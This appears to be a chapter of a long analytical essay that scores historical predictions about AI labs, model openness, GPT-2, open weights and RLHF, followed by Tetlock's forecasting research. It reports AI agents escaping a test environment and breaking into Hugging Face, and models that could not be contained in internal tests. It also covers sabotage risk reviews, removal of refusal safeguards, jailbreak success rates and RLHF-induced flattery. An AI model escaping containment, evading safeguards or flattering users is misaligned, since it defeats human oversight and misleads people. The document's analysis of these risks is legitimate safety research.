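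Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that if many people had powerful AI, no single person or small group could dominate the rest. They expected a balance among many owners to provide safety, as Kenneth Waltz did with nuclear weapons. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?*. He argued that sharing AI would help only if the main danger was a bad owner. If AI was hard to control, he wrote, sharing it would give careless builders the same chance to develop it as careful ones. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation by turning the question into who should own AI.

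In its 2018 charter, OpenAI recognised the danger of a race and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It has never publicly used that clause. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm to raise money for computing power, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest evidence of acceleration. Google had similar chatbots but had held them back. Its managers declared a "code red", according to The New York Times, and the company released a competitor within months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". It is less clear how much OpenAI sped up the underlying technology, because Google researchers had invented the design behind ChatGPT in 2017.

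OpenAI's structure did not protect it from commercial pressure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led research on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh its mission against profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares.

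OpenAI's founders also started competitors. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023, saying that an AI whose goal was to understand the universe would keep people around because they are interesting. This is close to the argument Yudkowsky had abandoned twenty years earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence.

### Anthropic

After leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. They announced plans to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called their approach a "middle way". He argued that refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

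One argument for founding an AI company to make AI safer is that safety researchers need access to advanced models, and other companies can copy the methods they develop. Another is that a successful company can show that caution is compatible with commercial success, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He describes one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, rivals usually become much more interested in that practice.

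Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued against the wider assumption behind this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She argued that the winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage, but if winning means building something that may kill everyone, including the winner, joining the race may be worse than losing it. Anthropic knew that it could add to the pressure. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it until after ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

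There is reasonable evidence that safety practices spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stricter precautions as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. But the evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea, so it might have spread without Anthropic.

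Anthropic has also let outsiders criticise its work. It showed METR unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) judged that a later report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. These reviews show that Anthropic's own assurances have not always been well founded.

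Competition has weakened some promises. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic had once held back its model to avoid speeding up the field, but it later became one of the leaders. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

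The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on safety in mid-2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. The grades support the claim that the three older safety-minded laboratories are more careful than some rivals, but they don't show that those laboratories are careful enough. xAI got a D even though it also began with an argument about safety.

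### The moves to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began saying publicly that AI was advancing too quickly. In June, according to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced work if necessary. In September Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development after its agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei called for slower progress the same month.

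In November, evidence appeared that AI was speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

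The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

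Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason if the race is dangerous, but outsiders can't check the conclusion properly without the evidence. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

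Some employees were more worried than the public documents suggest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and nobody knows what share of the staff agrees with them, but unlike outside critics, they have access to the unreleased models.

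OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even at a cost.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. But the delay does little to postpone more dangerous models unless Anthropic's rivals also wait.

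Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic was a public company by then, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, so investors do not seem to have expected the measures to cost it much.

The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is a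 big change from 2015, when OpenAI's founders worried mainly about who would own AI. But Altman and Brockman still argued that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI's political activity also made some people doubt its commitment. When it published an earlier set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good, but pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying for industry-friendly policies.

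### The world without these laboratories

Amodei claims that a company run in this way can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This is a prediction about net effect, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that a laboratory has a chance *s* of being the first to build an AI capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is first, the risk of catastrophe is *c*. If someone else is first, the risk is *o*. Without the laboratory, the risk would have been *u*. Then:

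change in risk = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *o* − *u*

Suppose the risk without the laboratory is 20 percent, the laboratory has a 30 percent chance of being first, and its care would halve the risk to 10 percent if it were first. If it has no effect on its rivals, the total risk falls to 17 percent. If its example makes them safer, so that their risk falls to 18 percent, the total is 15.6 percent. But if the extra competition raises their risk to 25 percent, the total is 20.5 percent. Founding the laboratory makes the world more dangerous if the rivals' risk rises above about 24.3 percent.

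None of these values is known, and *u* is the hardest to estimate. It depends on when Google or somebody else would have built similar systems, how carefully they would have done so, and what the founders and their staff would have done instead. If Anthropic's researchers had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or sped it up. The time left to prepare also matters. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, a laboratory that brings powerful AI forward by two years has to lower the risk by more than two points in other ways to make AI safer overall.

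Researchers could narrow the range of estimates. Google's internal plans from before ChatGPT would show how long it had intended to wait before releasing a chatbot, and records of when companies began work on their safety policies would show whether they were copying Anthropic. Researchers would still lack a comparison like Quiggin's between Australia, which prepared for the year 2000 computer problem, and Italy, which barely did. These laboratories have influenced even the companies that ignored their advice, so there is no unaffected country or company to compare with the rest.

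Supporters can argue that powerful AI was probably coming anyway, because computing power was getting cheaper and Google, Meta and Chinese companies had ample money and talent. Without these laboratories, the leading companies might have employed fewer safety researchers and published no safety policies. METR could assess Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic agreed. Governments may also take warnings more seriously from people who profit from the technology and still ask for limits on it. If a few years of AI development matter more than the rest, having people in charge who are willing to stop could be very valuable.

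The opposing case is that these organisations sped up work on human-level AI, which few people were trying to build in 2010. DeepMind made the goal respectable, OpenAI showed that larger models worked and that the public wanted them, and Anthropic added a third well-funded competitor. Each new laboratory gave the others a reason not to wait. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He notes that Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place. If even the best current safety practices are far from sufficient, spreading them achieves little, and the years lost to faster development might have been used to find better ones.

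The record supports the critics' prediction about speed fairly well, at least for public competition after ChatGPT. It also supports the laboratories' prediction that rivals would copy some of their practices. Neither result shows whether the world is safer. A faster race can still have a better outcome if more careful people are in it, and the danger can grow faster than the protection even as safety policies spread. Anthropic's delay is an early test of whether competitors will copy a precaution that slows them down. OpenAI's proposal is a hopeful sign, but by early December the companies had not agreed on any common limit.

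### The predictions scored

The verdicts concern the effect on risk unless the table says otherwise.

| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | Yudkowsky | Building superintelligence sooner: safer | Single-mechanism | Open, but Yudkowsky rejected it by the end of 2002 |
| 2008 | Legg | Solving safety before building AI: little effect, because others would win | Single-mechanism | Mixed: right that the institute would not win, wrong about its influence |
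| 2010 | DeepMind's founders | Careful builders in the lead: safer | Single-mechanism | Open |
| 2013 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | More competing teams: more dangerous | Quantitative model | Open |
| 2015 | OpenAI's founders | AI spread among many owners: safer | Single-mechanism | Open, though the nonprofit did come to need investors |
| 2015 | Alexander | Sharing AI that is hard to control: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |
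| 2021 | Anthropic's founders | A safety-minded laboratory at the frontier: safer | Multi-channel | Open: some practices spread, but competition grew |
| 2022 | Grace | Joining a race to build dangerous AI: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2026 | Amodei | Slower progress, with legal limits: safer | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Shared limits on AI's abilities: safer | Multi-channel | Open |
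| 2026 | Mowshowitz | Leading the race in order to set an example: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Open |

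## Publishing AI models and safety methods

A laboratory that builds an AI model has to decide how much of it to release. OpenAI's founders expected that spreading AI widely would make it safer, but a little over three years later the company held back a model because it feared people would misuse it. Researchers also publish methods for making AI safer, some of which have made it more useful and profitable.

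### Bostrom on openness

Before OpenAI held anything back, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) what would happen if developers published more of their code and ideas. He expected mostly good effects in the near term, because more people could use existing tools at little cost. For the longer term, he considered the problems of making very advanced AI do what its designers intend and ensuring that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

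Bostrom thought openness would speed up AI only modestly. He thought it might still leave safety researchers further behind, because they would probably share most of their work anyway and so gain less from a general increase in openness.

He worried more about the race between developers. If everyone has the same code, the leader has a smaller advantage and so less chance to pause for safety work. DeepMind's plan relied on being able to pause.

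Openness could also help with safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outside experts could correct some of that bias.

OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs controlled by many people would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, partly because developers who share code may all build AIs with the same flaw. He also considered a strategy of sharing openly at first and stopping later, which would avoid much of the danger. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time hasn't made a credible promise to share.

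He concluded that open code and science could increase the danger around the time very advanced AI arrives. But sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to him, as long as it didn't reveal too much else.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It could write a page of coherent text, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. The company therefore released only a version about 8 percent of the full size. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

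In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI described its decision not to release the full model as an experiment. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people often attribute it to OpenAI.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, said that academics who study language had reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl pointed out that withholding the model made it seem more impressive and kept anyone from checking it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

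In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full model's size, then a half-size version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that the time between releases let people study the risks and benefits of each version.

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The half-size model had scored 6.72, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little danger. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it couldn't know about every threat.

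That autumn, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he surveyed could not tell them from real ones. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

Others had copied the model by then, including Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was easy to replicate but thought the staged release might set a useful precedent.

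### A false alarm or an early one?

The warning looks wrong for GPT-2 itself. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no serious malicious campaign using it has come to light. A lack of harm after release is better evidence than a lack of harm while access was restricted, just as the safety record of recombinant DNA became informative once officials relaxed the rules. But much better models soon replaced GPT-2, so the test was fairly short.

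OpenAI's defenders reply that the warning was about later models. The company's statements partly support them. The February announcement said that concerns about safety and security might grow over time, and in August OpenAI repeated that the problems would "grow, rather than diminish". But OpenAI also said it was withholding GPT-2 because GPT-2 itself was dangerous, and that part of the forecast was wrong.

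Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the episode after five years in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use had been producing low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. He and his colleagues had also imagined opponents as skilled as themselves, but misuse spread when the tools became easy enough for anyone to use.

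Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. Withholding it could not have worked for long anyway, because the cost of training it fell, by his rough estimate, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later.

By 2025 there was ample evidence of each kind of misuse. By May, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted 1,271 unreliable sites written largely by AI. In August Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass as qualified engineers and get remote jobs at American companies. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women and of children, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Criminals and spies also used AI for hacking, which was not on the 2019 list. Anthropic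 reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in only a few cases, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected companies and open-source groups, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argued that this time there was concrete evidence of danger. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser it produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

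Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw a repeat of the GPT-2 episode, because Anthropic warned about the model and later added safeguards and sold it. That sequence doesn't show that the warning was insincere, since a company that wanted to give defenders time would do the same. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objected that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and may draw money away from repairing weak systems. If open models catch up within months, a restricted release makes people safer only to the extent that defenders use those months.

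### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the parameters it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, and the developer can't take the weights back or see how people use them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. That July, Meta made the weights of Llama 2 available to almost everyone.

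Critics predicted that users would remove the safeguards. Researchers soon did so with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. In another 2023 experiment, Gopal and colleagues gave participants Llama 2 with its safeguards removed and asked them to pretend they wanted to cause a pandemic. Some obtained nearly all the key information needed to acquire the 1918 influenza virus. Gopal's team warned that future open models would be more dangerous. But no comparison group tried the same task using only the internet, so the experiment could not show how much the model had helped.

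Mark Zuckerberg predicted in July 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones. He argued that more people would examine them for faults, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to keep smaller bad actors in check. The institutions' advantage in computing power helps most where defence benefits from scale, as in scanning software for flaws, and helps less against a home-made weapon that they notice only after somebody has used it. But a year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

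The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a review of open-weight models the same month as Zuckerberg's essay. It assessed how much risk open weights added beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future, and recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

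Sexual abuse imagery is the clearest harm so far. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It had reported in 2023 that offenders were running open image models on their own computers, where no company could detect them. The Grok scandal shows that a closed service can also cause such harm on a large scale, but xAI could change Grok once people complained.

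Evidence about rarer dangers is weaker. Nobody is known to have used an open model to make a biological weapon, but a few years without a known case are little evidence about such a rare event. OpenAI tested the danger more directly before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was at most slightly better than existing open models. That is good evidence about one release, but the comparison with existing open models becomes less reassuring with every release, because each new open model raises the baseline for the next.

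Known cases of misuse may also be unrepresentative, because most of the detailed reports come from companies monitoring their own closed services, and nobody can produce such a report about a model running on a criminal's laptop.

Open weights have helped safety research, sometimes in ways that also help attackers. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each one refused a request. The finding helped explain how refusal works, but it also gave people a way to switch refusal off with little computing power.

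One country's restrictions on releasing models might achieve little. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. That October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average only about three months behind the best closed ones. American testers found that R1 was less safe than its American rivals. When they used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. If Meta and OpenAI had released nothing, some users would have downloaded R1 instead.

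### Training on human preferences

Bostrom had approved of sharing safety techniques if this didn't reveal too much other information. Reinforcement learning from human feedback became the most important test of that condition.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. They wanted to avoid a known danger in giving a learning system a goal, which is that if the goal is badly written, the system may do something nobody wanted. People can easily say which of two backflips looks better, even though a formula for a good one is hard to write. Christiano's team trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare about 900 pairs of short video clips of its movements.

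For a language model, people compare two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should choose A about 73 percent of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to write strange answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

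In 2022 OpenAI applied this to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, after first training it on answers that people had written. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

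The safety results were more mixed. On one test the new models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. The training had made them better at doing what users wanted, whether or not it was harmful.

### Did a safety method speed up AI?

OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which became very popular within weeks of its release in November 2022. Some people who worried about AI then accused safety researchers of solving a commercial problem for AI companies and bringing dangerous AI closer.

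Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, replied in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the method had added little to the commercial value of AI so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that it would become more important, but that companies would have invented it themselves by then. He believed that without it, people would have underestimated their models for longer and progress would later have been more sudden. He also thought that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as how to train an AI whose answers people can't judge.

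Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He thought the method had been central to ChatGPT's success, and so to the surge of investment that followed.

A later experiment supports Christiano's claim about imitation. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues trained a Meta model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without human comparisons of answers. Judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65 percent of the time. But a product's popularity may depend more on avoiding embarrassment than on average quality. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a science model trained without human feedback, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it wrote convincing nonsense. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was polite, often refused offensive requests, and stayed online.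 The two products differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for Habryka's view.

The disagreement is over months or perhaps a few years. As with the founding of the laboratories, the method makes AI safer overall only if its benefits outweigh the loss of time to prepare, and nobody has measured the benefits or the lost time.

The method also has a safety flaw, because people sometimes prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had led ChatGPT to praise users' bad ideas. The company later explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

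### Do safety tests measure safety?

If a safety method also makes AI more capable, a company can describe ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often safety tests would allow this. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests.

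| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −28 to −43% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. They also found that results can depend on the formula used. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model estimates its own uncertainty, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, because it also improves when the model gets more answers right. A measure that isolates the match between confidence and accuracy had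 a correlation of only 20 percent.

These figures have several weaknesses. Companies that can afford larger models can also afford more safety training, so a correlation doesn't show that capability caused the improvement. A property can matter for safety even if it improves automatically, since a patient benefits from fewer false medical answers whatever the cause. The figure for biological weapons is almost true by definition, because the test rates models as more dangerous the more they know, and more capable models know more. The sample is also small. Even if all 26 models were independent, a correlation of −28 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −60 to +12 percent.

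Newer measurements support the broader claim that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions in simulated tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores for biological risks. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

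The relationship between capability and safety depends heavily on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and scores on misalignment tests among 21 models, but +0.07 among 19 newer ones. In a basic test of resistance to misuse, half of the 22 models tested refused every harmful request, so the test could no longer distinguish between those models. Among similarly capable models, safety varied by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) likewise reported that safety training made AI agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

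### The predictions scored

| Date | Forecaster | Predicted direction | Way of reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bostrom | Open code and science: safer at first, possibly more dangerous near very advanced AI | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2017 | Bostrom | Sharing safety techniques: safer, if little else leaks | Multi-channel | Open: human-feedback training also had commercial value |
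| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Learning goals from human preferences: safer | Single-mechanism | Mixed: more truthful answers, but also flattery and obedience to harmful requests |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Full release of GPT-2: more dangerous | Multi-channel | Wrong, as far as anyone knows |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Later language models: more misuse | Multi-channel | Right, though slower and milder than Clark had expected |
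| 2019 | Cohen | Withholding GPT-2: more dangerous, through slower countermeasures | Single-mechanism | Mixed: right about copying, open on countermeasures |
| 2023 | Gopal and colleagues | Future open models: more dangerous, through pandemics | Single-mechanism | Open |
| 2023 | Christiano | Human-feedback research: safer on balance, with little acceleration | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2023 | Habryka | Human-feedback research: more dangerous, through faster investment | Single-mechanism | Open |
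| 2024 | Zuckerberg | Open weights: safer | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2024 | NTIA | Restricting open weights: no clear gain in safety yet | Multi-channel | Open |
| 2024 | Ren and colleagues | More capable models: not automatically safer | Multi-channel | Right so far |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Giving defenders Mythos Preview first: safer | Single-mechanism | Open |

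## Which ways of reasoning did better

Many of the safety predictions in the cases above are still unresolved, so they can't show which way of reasoning works best. Psychologists have scored much larger sets of forecasts, but those forecasts are usually about whether an event will happen within a few years. The results help here only if skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to predicting what a technology will do.

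### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to predict political and economic events, then waited to see what happened. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from the growth of emerging markets to the risk of war between states. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000, probably because it counts each outcome separately.

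Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always quotes the historical average can be perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, because they give dangerous and safe years the same probability.

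After Tetlock published the results in 2005, many reviewers wrote that experts had done no better than chimps throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call this an exaggeration, but they agree that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On subjects such as changes of leader, the experts also had trouble beating the simple assumption that events would keep happening as often as before.

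How the experts thought mattered more than what they had studied. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explained most events through one big idea, from foxes, who drew on many ideas and were quicker to doubt themselves. According to LeCompte's summary in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes consistently did better, and hedgehogs predicted too much change. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because they knew many facts they could use to defend their theory.

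Tetlock's comparison of hedgehogs and foxes is probably the strongest evidence against single-mechanism reasoning, but hedgehogs and single-mechanism forecasters aren't quite the same. Tetlock classified people with a questionnaire and did not count the mechanisms in their arguments. A hedgehog can list six mechanisms that all follow from one theory, and a fox may decide that one mechanism is large enough to settle the matter, as Molina and Rowland did with chlorine and ozone. Listing more possibilities can also make forecasts worse. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they found too many of them plausible, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. Foxes were the most prone to this mistake.

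### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Most of those forecasts covered five years or less. Tetlock had also asked a few people for longer ones in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts on two subjects that change slowly: which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one, and which national borders would move.

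The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than an even chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so they were not simply predicting that every country would become one. On borders, the two groups scored essentially the same, with specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092. With longer forecast periods, errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast.

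A likely reason for the contrast is that a bomb programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, while a border may move because of a sudden war or a government's collapse. But the evidence is thin. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose easy questions from a calm period to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

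The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists said 11 percent on average and the others 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, as did people who considered deterrence robust. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on this subject, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

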